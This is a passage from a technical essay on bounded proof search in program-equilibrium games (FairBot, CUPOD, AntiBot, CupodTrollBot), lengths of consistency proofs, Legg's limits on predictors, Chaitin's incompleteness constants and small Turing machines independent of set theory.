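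Abbreviations matter because proofs repeat the same long expressions. The sentence that FairBot tries to prove contains the source code of both programs. If the code is 10,000 symbols long and a proof mentions it 500 times, writing it out each time takes five million symbols. An abbreviation reduces this to 10,000 symbols plus 500 short names. Abbreviations also limit the expansion that comes from checking a proof, because a check that copied out the whole proof at each of its n steps would take about n² symbols.

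The system must also encode proofs as numbers efficiently. Pudlák's coding of proofs as bit strings does this, because the numeral is about as long as the proof. Gödel's 1931 scheme produces numerals that are far too long. It assigns a whole number to each kind of symbol and encodes a formula as a product of primes, with the first prime raised to the number of the first symbol, the second prime to the number of the second, and so on. A formula of ten symbols therefore has a number of at least 6,469,693,230, the product of the first ten primes. The scheme encodes a proof in the same way, with the numbers of its formulas as exponents. A proof consisting of only that formula has a number of at least 2^6,469,693,230, and its binary numeral is more than six billion digits long. A system that checked proofs by first writing out such numerals would have exponential expansion or worse.

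### Changing the encoding

The growth condition shows which changes the theorem can absorb:

| Numerals | Expansion of an n-symbol proof | What the budget must outgrow | Is a budget of k enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | a multiple of n | every multiple of log k | Yes |
| Binary | n² | every multiple of (log k)² | Yes |
| Binary | 2^n | every power of k | No |
| Unary | a multiple of n | every multiple of k | No |

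Quadratic expansion doesn't break the guarantee, because the proof being expanded has only N plus a multiple of log k symbols, and k eventually outgrows the square of that. It does raise the threshold at which the guarantee starts. With the invented figures from above, a proof of about 1,004,000 symbols would expand to about a trillion, so the threshold would be a budget of a trillion symbols instead of a billion.

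Binary numerals reduce the length of k's numeral from k to log k, but exponential expansion reverses this reduction, because 2 raised to the power of log k is k. With a multiple of 100 log k in the exponent, the expanded proof has at least k^100 symbols, which exceeds k at every size. A larger budget doesn't help, because the length of the proof grows faster than the budget.

With unary numerals, specialising a proof to a particular k takes at least k symbols. The inner budget would have to be larger than k but still fit into k after expansion, so the theorem no longer covers FairBot.

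The growth condition is sufficient for cooperation, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. If it fails, a different argument might still give a short proof of cooperation. Proving defection requires showing that every proof of cooperation exceeds the budget.

If numerals are written in unary, both FairBots defect. The sentence that FairBot tries to prove includes its source code, which contains the numeral for k, so the sentence alone is longer than the budget of k symbols. This argument fails if the budget is modestly larger, such as 10k symbols, because the sentence may well fit. The outcome is then unknown, since the theorem still does not apply: it requires a budget that eventually exceeds every multiple of k.

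A larger budget restores cooperation even with unary numerals. If expansion is linear, a budget of k² outgrows every multiple of k, so the theorem applies again. The sentence can refer to this budget as "k times k" without writing out k² symbols. For one particular system, a large enough fixed multiple of k would be enough. The theorem requires a budget that outgrows every multiple only because it leaves the system's constants unspecified. The notation affects how large the budget must be relative to the number that describes it, and programmers who control both can compensate for a bad notation.

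*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes groups of agents whose cooperation can be proved with a lemma of James Payor. The lemma says that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, where □ means "it is provable that", then it also proves x. Using the lemma doesn't require constructing a self-referring sentence, and according to the post, the proofs are roughly three times more efficient than those that use Löb's theorem. This would lower the threshold, but the agents have to search for a proof of a different sentence from FairBot's.

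### Two different agents

Two copies of FairBot share the same program and proof budget. Cooperation between different programs requires a slightly larger budget. Critch and colleagues study an agent called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC plays against FairBot, the two agents search for proofs of different sentences. Both sentences follow from "both agents cooperate" in a few extra lines, which take some fixed number of characters, c.

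Critch and colleagues handle this constant in the theorem by setting f(k) to half of k and considering only budgets larger than 2c. A proof of mutual cooperation that fits in half the budget then leaves at least c characters for the extra lines. Half of k still outgrows every multiple of log k, so the two agents cooperate for large k.

Differences in budget cause more trouble. Suppose one FairBot has a budget of ten billion symbols, while its opponent's budget is a random-looking number with a hundred billion binary digits. The sentence the first FairBot needs to prove includes the opponent's source code, which contains that number, so the sentence is too long to write down within its budget. For any fixed budget, some opponent causes this problem.

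Critch therefore lets the budget depend on the length of the opponent's program. An agent with parameter k that faces a program of length ℓ may search proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where the function G sets the allowance for length. The agent must cooperate whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists within that limit. Any two such agents, even with entirely different code, cooperate with each other if both parameters are large enough and G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f satisfies the growth condition of the bounded theorem.

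The 2^ℓ converts ℓ, the length of the opponent's program, into an approximate bound on n, the opponent's parameter. This is needed because the growth condition is about n, but the agent's allowance depends on ℓ. The program has to contain n, which takes about log n symbols in binary, so n can be as large as about 2^ℓ. An allowance based on f(2^ℓ) is therefore large enough for any parameter the program could contain.

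With f(k) = k, the allowance is exponential in the length of the opponent's program. For a 1,000-symbol program, the allowance is more than 6 × 2^1000 symbols, or about 6 × 10^301, far more than any computer could store. But f only has to grow faster than the expansion of every multiple of log k. If expansion is linear, f(k) = (log k)² is enough, and the allowance for the same program drops to just over 6 × 1,000², or six million symbols. If expansion is quadratic, f(k) = (log k)³ is enough, and the allowance is about six billion symbols. The theorem requires an exponential allowance only when expansion is exponential or close to it.

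The smaller allowance has a drawback, because the growth condition applies only for sufficiently large k. With the invented figures for N, specialisation and expansion, k overtakes the overheads at about one billion, but (log k)² does not overtake them until k reaches about 2^109,000. A theorem that relied on f alone would then guarantee cooperation only between agents with parameters larger than that, so the impossibly large number would have moved from the allowance into the threshold. A more careful count that also used the k symbols every agent has regardless of its opponent might avoid such a number in both places.

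### A condition the system must prove for itself

Levine writes that Critch's theorem requires "internal domination" and refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", but does not define the condition or describe the repair. The 2016 proof has a gap that fits the term "internal domination". In step 5, Critch shows from outside the system that the total length of the proof eventually falls below the budget, then uses this inequality inside the system, where it would also have to be proved. Critch published the theorem in a journal in 2019, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. The restatement of that version by Critch and colleagues also imposes the growth condition only from outside the system.

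The difference shows up in a contrived budget f(k), computed by a program that checks whether any number below k encodes a proof of a contradiction in the system. The program returns 0 if it finds one and k otherwise. If the system is consistent, the program always returns k, so this budget grows exactly as fast as FairBot's.

Let p[k] be the sentence "no number below k encodes a proof of a contradiction". The system can prove that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k] is true, because f(k) is 0 whenever p[k] is false, and no proof has 0 symbols. By the theorem, the system would then prove p[k] for all large k, and so prove its own consistency, which no consistent system can do, by Gödel's second theorem. The bounded theorem therefore fails for this budget, even though the budget equals k for every k.

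The system can't prove that the contrived budget keeps growing, since that would again mean proving its own consistency. It can prove this for a program that simply returns k. So the theorem needs the system to be able to prove that the budget outgrows the overheads, which depends on how the budget is described as well as on its values. FairBot's budget is just k, and Peano arithmetic can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed constant plus any fixed multiple of log k or (log k)². This gap therefore doesn't threaten the result for two FairBots, provided that the expansion function is simple and the system can also prove its bound.

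Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a different worry. The axioms of Peano arithmetic describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in structures with extra, "non-standard" numbers that are larger than all the ordinary ones. Stevens argued that the threshold for k might be non-standard, in which case no FairBot that anyone could run would reach it. But the threshold in Critch's theorem is fixed from outside the system, as an ordinary number that depends on the lengths of actual proofs. FairBot also checks actual strings, so its search doesn't depend on which structure the axioms describe. The objection would apply if the system proved only that some threshold exists, without anyone being able to name it.

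### How large the budget has to be

Nobody has calculated the threshold for a standard formal system. The example's figure of one billion symbols comes from invented constants. Finding the real figure would require fixing a formal system and a coding of proofs, writing out the proof in full to find N, and bounding the expansion with an explicit constant.

Levine poses this as an open problem for mathematicians, in two parts. The general part is to bound how much Löb's theorem lengthens proofs. Given a k-symbol proof of "if □P, then P", how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require, as a function of k and the length of P? Levine thinks a polynomial bound with explicit constants, for even one standard system, would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The other part is to find an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot cooperate.

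Levine also suggests that, before any of this, one could run bounded proof search in a weak formal system for two specific agents and record the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would show whether this threshold grows polynomially with the length of their programs. The experiment could also reveal proofs much shorter than Critch's, since his argument gives only an upper bound on the threshold.

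A short proof can still take very long to find. The search routine published by Critch and colleagues tries all strings of Python's 100 printable characters in alphabetical order. There are 10^2,000 strings of 1,000 characters, so the routine cannot feasibly search them all even with a budget of 1,000 characters, let alone a billion. But the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they only have to check it.

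This shortcut requires programmers to know the proof in advance, and its details vary with the code of the two agents. Critch and colleagues expect practical versions to rely on the search heuristics that existing proof assistants use. They conjecture that two FairBots built this way could find their proof and cooperate on a retail computer. They leave open how different the two programs could be before the search became too slow.

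## Proving that a bounded search has failed

Two copies of FairBot can cooperate without a proof that any search fails, but many other matches require such a proof. A program such as FairBot or CUPOD takes a default action when its search finds nothing. To predict that default action, an opponent has to prove that no suitable proof exists within the program's budget.

When a search with a particular budget fails, the system can prove that it failed, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But a proof that checks them one by one would be exponentially longer than the budget. A bounded agent needs a much shorter proof, and if both players have a budget of k, that proof has to fit into k symbols too.

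### A program that does the opposite of what it proves

Duclaux and colleagues use a program they call AntiBot to show that some certificates do not fit. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols of the sentence φ, "AntiBot defects against AntiBot". If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects.

Suppose φ has a proof of at most k symbols. The system proves only true statements, so AntiBot defects. But AntiBot also finds the proof, so it cooperates. It can't do both, so φ has no such proof. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which makes φ true.

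Suppose that whenever a search of budget k failed, the system could prove the resulting default action within k symbols. AntiBot's search fails and it defects by default, so the system could prove φ within k symbols. That contradicts the previous paragraph.

The argument also gives a minimum length for AntiBot's certificate. Adding a few lines about AntiBot's code turns the certificate into a proof of φ, and every proof of φ has more than k symbols. The added lines have to write out k, so their length grows like a power of log k. The certificate is therefore longer than k minus this small term. Logicians have studied how much longer it must be through the finite consistency statement Con(n), which asserts that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

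### How long a proof of Con(n) has to be

AntiBot's sentence φ is true exactly when φ has no proof of at most k symbols. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, uses such a sentence to find a lower bound on the length of proofs of Con(n) in the system that Con(n) is about. The argument goes back to his unpublished 1979 manuscript. It applies to AntiBot as follows.

Suppose again that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. By checking that proof, the system can prove that AntiBot's search succeeds and that AntiBot cooperates. The check takes up to e(k) symbols, where e is the proof expansion function. Combined with the proof of φ, this gives a proof of a contradiction in roughly k + e(k) symbols. So if no contradiction has a proof of that length, AntiBot's search fails and φ is true. The system can carry out this reasoning in a few lines. Adding those lines to a proof of Con(n), for n of about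 k + e(k), therefore gives a proof of φ. So the proof of Con(n) must have about k symbols or more.

The bound depends on the expansion function. If expansion is quadratic, n is about k², so a proof of Con(n) needs at least about √n symbols. Friedman's manuscript gave only n^(1/4), because it applied a quadratic expansion twice. He now expects expansion to be nearly linear, which would make the bound nearly linear too. In general, the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on the system. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this bound is exponential in the length of the sentence Con(n), which takes only about log n symbols to write.

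Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the lower bound. If a system could prove "Con(n) holds for every n", it could prove each instance by substituting the numeral for n, which takes about log n symbols. For large n, this is fewer than the n^ε symbols that the lower bound requires.

Friedman also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pudlák proved in 1986 that they do for many systems. His proof uses an argument about truth instead of a search through strings. The axioms are true, each rule of inference preserves truth, and "0 = 1" is false, so no proof ends in "0 = 1". No consistent system of this kind can define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for the formulas of limited complexity that can appear in a proof of n symbols. The definition and the proofs about it have lengths polynomial in n.

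| Formal system | Shortest proof is at least | Shortest proof is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic, or standard set theory | n^ε | a polynomial in n |
| A theory with finitely many axioms that can code sequences | n^ε | a polynomial in n |
| The same kind of theory, with Rosser's C-rule | a multiple of n/(log n)² | a multiple of n |

Once a proof has shown that an object exists, the C-rule allows it to name the object instead of repeating its description. The lower bound n^ε holds for all reasonably strong arithmetical theories whose axioms a computer can recognise in polynomial time. The upper bound may not hold for all of these theories. Pudlák shows that if one of his conjectures is true, some theories with infinitely many axioms have no polynomial-length proofs of their own Con(n).

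All these bounds count symbols. *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1988) discusses counting lines instead. A budget in lines would be useless to a bounded agent. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) cites a theorem by Samuel Buss that, for one standard proof system, no algorithm can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n lines.

The bounds also allow a proof to reuse an earlier line any number of times. In a tree-shaped proof, each line can support only one later step, so a line that is needed twice must be derived twice. In his 2016 paper, Pudlák warns that converting a proof to tree form may lengthen it exponentially, which happens if one simply copies every reused line. His 1998 survey includes a better conversion, due to Krajíček, which keeps all earlier lines in one growing conjunction and lengthens the proof only polynomially. The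 form of proof can therefore change the exponents in the table, but polynomial bounds stay polynomial.

Duclaux and colleagues use tree-shaped proofs. Each node holds a set of formulas, and a proof's length is the total number of symbols in its nodes, including symbols in formulas carried over from one node to the next. They prove that expansion in this system is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16, whereas Critch and colleagues had assumed that it was linear. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean formalisation, which has about 159,000 lines. The bound on expansion accounts for 96,000 of them.

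With a polynomial of degree 16, FairBot still cooperates with its copy for large enough k, as it does with quadratic expansion, but the guarantee starts only at very large k. Even if every constant were 1, k would stay above (log k)^16 only beyond about 2^108. In Friedman's argument, the same polynomial gives a lower bound of about n^(1/16). For n = 1,000,000, that is between two and three symbols, fewer than it takes to write Con(n). The true lengths may be far from these bounds, but nobody has better ones for this system.

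### A match that depends on one certificate

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD. With budget k, it searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly the code of CUPOD with budget k. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise, it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues work out what happens when it plays against FairBot, which they call DupocBot.

FairBot's code differs from CUPOD's, so CupodTrollBot is trying to prove a false statement. Its search fails at every budget, so it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search of budget k fails.

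The outcome, with FairBot's action listed first, is (C, C) if the proof fits and (D, C) if it doesn't. With the payoffs from the previous section, both players get 3 points in the first case. In the second, FairBot gets 5 and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

This is hard even though the system can easily prove that the two codes differ. That proof rules out another proof that they are the same only if the system is consistent. The certificate therefore contains most of a consistency proof, and Duclaux and colleagues make the connection precise. We can reconstruct the reduction in three steps.

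1. Suppose that FairBot finds a proof, of at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

2. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails. With a few more lines about its code, the system can prove that no proof of at most k symbols shows FairBot's code to be CUPOD's.

3. Any statement follows from a contradiction in a few lines, including the false statement that the codes are the same. If there were a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, adding these lines would give a proof of the false statement within k symbols. Step 2 rules this out, so the system has proved that no contradiction is that short.

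The result is a proof of Con(k − O(log k)) that has k + O(log² k) symbols. The subtracted term accounts for the length of the false statement, which contains the numeral for k. The added term accounts for the extra lines in steps 2 and 3, which also contain the numeral. One would expect the square if the proof works through the numeral digit by digit, in about log k steps that each repeat up to log k symbols. For k = 1,000,000, log k is about 20 and its square about 400. If the hidden constants were both ten, the two terms would be 200 and 4,000 symbols, or 0.02% and 0.4% of k.

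The converse nearly holds too. Suppose the system can prove Con(n), for some n slightly above k, in slightly fewer than k symbols. Since it can also prove in a few lines that the codes differ, it can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates.

So the outcome depends on whether the shortest proof of Con(n) has fewer or more than n symbols. For n = 1,000,000, if the proof has n/2 symbols, FairBot needs about 500,000 symbols out of a budget of 1,000,000 and cooperates. If it has 2n symbols, FairBot needs about 2,000,000 and defects. A theorem that holds only up to a constant factor cannot distinguish these cases, and the bounds in the table are even looser. Even with the C-rule, where the bounds nearly meet, they allow any length from about 2,500 to a million symbols, before counting the unknown constants. Friedman remarks that the details of the formal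 system do not matter in this way for Gödel's ordinary theorem, but are "of paramount importance" for the finite version.

Counting bits instead of symbols would not change the answer, because it multiplies the budget and the length of the proof by about the same factor. But a different proof system, such as one that allows reused lines, could change the ratio between n and the length of the shortest proof of Con(n), and so change how FairBot acts.

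Duclaux and colleagues leave the question open and prove what happens in each case. Nine of the 78 pairings of their twelve programs depend on certificates of this kind. The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC depends on two such certificates. If CIMCIC can prove within k symbols that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both players cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

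### Larger budgets and stronger systems

Raising FairBot's budget while leaving CupodTrollBot's at k settles the match between them. Doubling both budgets doesn't, because that also doubles the search FairBot has to reason about. If the shortest proof of Con(n) has 2n symbols, a budget slightly above 2k is enough for FairBot to cooperate. If it has n² symbols and k is a million, FairBot needs a budget of about a trillion. Pudlák's upper bound for Peano arithmetic should carry over to this system, which adds only two constants and an axiom about them, so some polynomial in k would be enough.

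If we instead raise only CupodTrollBot's budget, to K, and leave FairBot's at k, FairBot defects once K^ε is clearly larger than k, while CupodTrollBot still cooperates. Any proof FairBot found would yield a proof of Con(n), for n just below K, in little more than k symbols, and the lower bound rules out a proof that short.

Agents with no limit on proof length face a version of the same problem, which a larger budget can't solve. PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. If the opponent is FairBot, the second claim means that FairBot's search fails. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore checks the second claim in PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

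Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot that makes both checks in the same system, within k symbols. When it plays against FairBot or its own copy, both players again cooperate if a certificate fits and defect if it doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues write that agents with budgets have no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget.

That is true in their framework, where every program searches in the same system. A programmer could still give FairBot a stronger system by adding the axiom that the original system is consistent. Each Con(n) would then follow by substitution in about log n symbols, so for large k FairBot would find its certificate and cooperate with CupodTrollBot.

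Any opponent that still uses the original system would then face the difficulty when it has to certify that the stronger FairBot's search failed. Pudlák conjectures that if one system proves the consistency of another, the weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for the stronger. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that, under such conjectures, a proof in the weaker system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. However, a small increase in strength may be harmless. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for a system that adds a weakened consistency axiom.

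### Swapping the two actions

The match between FairBot and CUPOD seems to raise the same difficulty twice, because each agent looks for a proof that would have to show that the other's search fails. Critch and colleagues listed the outcome as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solve it for their system at every budget, without calculating the length of any certificate.

The argument relies on CUPOD being FairBot with the two actions swapped. The system has one constant for cooperation and one for defection. An axiom states that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the two constants in every step of a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

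Exchanging the constants in "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot" should give "FairBot defects against CUPOD". Naming each program by the ordinary numeral for its code would prevent this, because the numeral contains neither constant and the exchange would leave it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program and its swapped version the same code number, and use the order of the two constants in the name to determine which program it refers to.

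FairBot and CUPOD then search, with the same budget, for proofs of two sentences that are swapped versions of each other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. That is impossible, because FairBot would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, and the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

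A proof and its swapped version have equal length because Duclaux and colleagues deliberately include two equivalent axioms: "either C is 0 and D is 1, or C is 1 and D is 0", and its swapped version, "either D is 0 and C is 1, or D is 1 and C is 0". The two mean the same but are different strings of symbols. If only the first were an axiom, a swapped proof would have to derive the second from it, which takes extra lines, and a tree-shaped proof might have to repeat the derivation at every use.

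Without the second axiom, a search and its swapped version might no longer succeed at the same budgets. For example, two FairBots might start to cooperate at a slightly different budget from the one at which two CUPODs start to defect. But the outcome of FairBot against CUPOD would stay the same, because the argument can be changed slightly so that it doesn't need the proofs to have equal lengths. Suppose that FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates. The swapped proof, however long it is, proves that FairBot defects, so FairBot does defect. But FairBot cooperates when it finds its proof, which is a contradiction. Similarly, if CUPOD found a proof that FairBot defects, the swapped proof would show that CUPOD cooperates, although CUPOD would be defecting. Both searches therefore fail.

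The symmetry itself is harder to drop. Suppose the system is ordinary Peano arithmetic, with cooperation written as 0 and defection as 1. Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a proof would turn the axiom x + 0 = x into the false statement x + 1 = x, so swapped proofs would no longer be valid. Because the system proves only true statements, FairBot still could not cooperate while CUPOD defects, but this does not rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Either of these outcomes would require one player to prove within k symbols that the other's search of budget k fails. By the reduction above, that would give a proof of Con(n), for n slightly below k, in little more than k symbols. If no proof of Con(n) is that short, FairBot still defects and CUPOD still cooperates.

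## What a predictor or proof system can handle, given its own size

FairBot's limits come from the length of the proofs it can search. The length of a program also limits what it can do, even with unlimited time, memory and data. No predictor can learn every sequence that is slightly more complex than itself, and no proof system can prove that a particular string is much more complex than the system. Both results hold up to a constant, and Chaitin has worked out the constant for the second.

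### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that read the start of an infinite sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor must give an answer for every possible input, but there is no limit on its running time. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it, even if nobody can tell which mistake was the last. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

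Some complex sequences are easy to learn. One example is a million random bits followed by 0s forever. A predictor that always answers 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth bit. It is hard for a single predictor to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity.

Legg shows that every predictor p gets some sequence entirely wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the earlier bits. For example, if p starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…

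A program that prints this sequence needs only the shortest program for p and a few instructions that run p on the output so far and write the opposite of its prediction. The sequence therefore has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of those instructions and doesn't depend on p. The argument also applies to predictors that give probabilities. The program can write whichever bit p assigns the lower probability, and p then does no better than guessing.

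### How large a general predictor has to be

If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats p must have complexity greater than n. That sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable.

Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size exists. It stores the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first k output bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and those that print a different sequence no longer match, so every prediction from then on is right. Without h, the predictor couldn't determine whether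 a program that had stopped printing would ever print again.

There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, so h fits into n + 1 bits. Marking where h ends takes another 2 log(n + 1) bits, and the fixed instructions add a constant. The smallest predictor that learns everything up to complexity n therefore has between n − c and n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) + c′ bits.

The constants matter more to this gap than the logarithm does. Suppose both constants are 400 bits, which is plausible given Tromp's figures for binary lambda calculus. For n below 400, the constant makes the lower bound trivial. For n = 1,000, the smallest predictor has between 600 and 1,421 bits, and the logarithm accounts for only 20 of the 821 bits in between. For n = 1,000,000, the range is 999,600 to 1,000,441 bits, so the size is known to within 0.1%. A better code for h might remove the logarithm, but a general predictor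 still couldn't be much shorter than n.

Legg then constructs single sequences that defeat all small predictors at once. The construction uses a combined predictor that always copies whichever predictor of fewer than n bits has made the fewest mistakes so far. On a sequence that this combined predictor mispredicts at every step, one of the current leaders is wrong each time, so every small predictor keeps making mistakes forever. The combined predictor has to contain the number of valid small predictors, which takes n bits plus a logarithmic overhead. The sequence therefore has a complexity of about n, and no predictor shorter than n bits can learn it.

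Computable sequences that no short predictor can learn take very long to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit of the first one whose output matches the data. The proof also works with 2^(2^n) or any other computable limit in place of 2^n.

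However, no bounded agent could run this predictor, which would need up to about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60, by the hundredth bit. If the predictor has to be fast, the original construction produces a sequence that it fails to predict and that takes hardly longer to print than the predictor takes to run, because flipping a bit adds almost no time. For predictors with limited time, the limit on size therefore applies to sequences that ordinary computers can produce.

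### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A similar construction limits proof systems. A program can list all the theorems of a formal theory by generating every proof in turn. Bédard defines the complexity N of a theory as the length of the shortest program that does this. Chaitin's theorem is that a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove "K(s) > N + c" for any particular string s. The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on the theory.

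The proof uses a search program made of c bits of fixed instructions followed by the N-bit program that lists the theorems. The instructions run the N-bit program, counting its bits as they read them, until it produces a theorem of the form "K(s) > N + c" for some s. They then print s and stop.

If such a theorem existed, this program of N + c bits would print s, so K(s) would be at most N + c. The theory could also prove this bound, since the computation is finite and can be checked step by step, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore has no such theorem. Yet "K(s) > N + c" is true for all but finitely many strings, because only finitely many programs have at most N + c bits.

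The constant covers the search loop, recognising theorems of the right form, counting the bits, and writing the number c itself. The program counts N instead of storing it, so it avoids the logarithmic overhead of writing N down.

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin wrote the search program in a version of LISP that he designed for the purpose, and found c = 4,872 bits. In his 1994 course notes, the constant for the same theorem was 2,359 bits. It more than doubled after he redid the software to make it easier to understand. The 4,872 bits encode 609 characters at eight bits each. Seven bits per character are enough for the standard character set, and using seven would reduce c by 609 bits.

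Chaitin also worked out constants for two related theorems. One concerns the halting probability, the chance that the reference machine halts when fed coin flips. A theory of N bits can determine at most N + 15,328 bits of this number, compared with N + 7,581 in the 1994 version. The other concerns LISP expressions that Chaitin calls elegant because no shorter expression has the same value. A theory must be at least N − 410 characters of LISP long to prove that an N-character expression is elegant.

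### Powerful predictors without proofs

Legg combined the two limits. For a given n, a program can list a theory's theorems, searching for one stating that a particular predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and print p if it finds one. Everything in this program except the number n has a fixed length, so the complexity of any p it prints is at most about log n plus a constant. But a predictor that learns all these sequences has complexity at least n − c. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so a consistent theory has no such theorem when n is large.

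Suppose that the theory, the search code and the other constants add up to 5,000 bits. Writing n in self-delimiting form takes about 21 more bits, so the theory can't prove that any predictor is this powerful once n exceeds roughly 5,021. Like the proof that no program computes K, this argument needs a compact notation for numbers.

Predictors with this ability still exist for every n, since Legg's construction gives one for the right value of h, but for large n the theory can't prove which value is right.

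Legg's theorem is about guarantees that cover every sequence up to complexity n, including those that are practically impossible to compute. For a guarantee that covers only sequences computable within 2^n steps, his paper gives a short predictor with a proof. His conclusion that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful prediction or reinforcement learning algorithms, and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental, therefore goes further than the theorem. Experiments couldn't establish the wider guarantee either, because any finite number of tests leaves almost all of the sequence unseen.

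Legg puts the value of n beyond which proofs are no longer possible "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of theory and machine, but gives no calculation. Checking this requires knowing how many bits it takes to describe a standard theory.

### How few bits set theory needs

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention that Chaitin's original 1971 paper measured complexity by the number of states of a Turing machine instead of bits. Researchers now apply the same measure to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard foundation of mathematics, by looking for the smallest Turing machine for which ZF cannot prove whether it halts.

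The usual design is a machine that goes through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice, which gives ZFC, doesn't change which machines the theory can prove never halt.

The first machine, in Yedidia's *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), had 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) reduced this to 7,910. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smaller machine relies on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. Aaronson's *Three announcements* reported, the same month as the smaller machine, one by Stefan O'Rear that searches for contradictions in set theory directly.

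The table gives the main steps since then. The last column assumes the encoding that Tromp uses for Turing machines.

| States | Date | Found by | Bits in the state table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | 237,300 |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 49,894 |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | 17,952 |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | 15,432 |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | 9,504 |
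| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | 7,370 |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | 5,080 |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | 4,600 |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | 4,300 |

The last three machines have computer-checked proofs. Most of the improvement came from better compilers and from choosing a more convenient theory to search. Wade's machine leaves out one of ZF's axioms, because ZF is consistent exactly if the remaining axioms are. The theory behind the 230-state machine appears to have only one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mathstodon. A 192-state machine that theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in November searches for contradictions in a different set theory, New Foundations, so it is not a new record for ZF.

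The 215-state machine therefore encodes a theory, the rules of logic and the search in about 4,300 bits (538 bytes), which is less than the text of Chaitin's search program. The theory is as strong as ZF in the sense that each is consistent exactly if the other is. About 1,350 of the bits record only the arbitrary order of the states, so the real content is below 3,000 bits.

For a theory with N = 4,300, Chaitin's constant of 4,872 would raise the limit to about 9,200 bits, and running a Turing machine inside LISP would add some more. Over half of the limit is overhead, and the total is still only a little more than a kilobyte. If someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and records the results, the chance that the string has a complexity of 9,200 bits or less is below 1 in 2^798, but the theory can't prove that the string is more complex than that.

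Legg's estimate of about 1,000 bits looks somewhat low, since the programs people have written suggest several thousand. A denser language than LISP would reduce that number, so the estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten.

### Whether the limit measures a theory's strength

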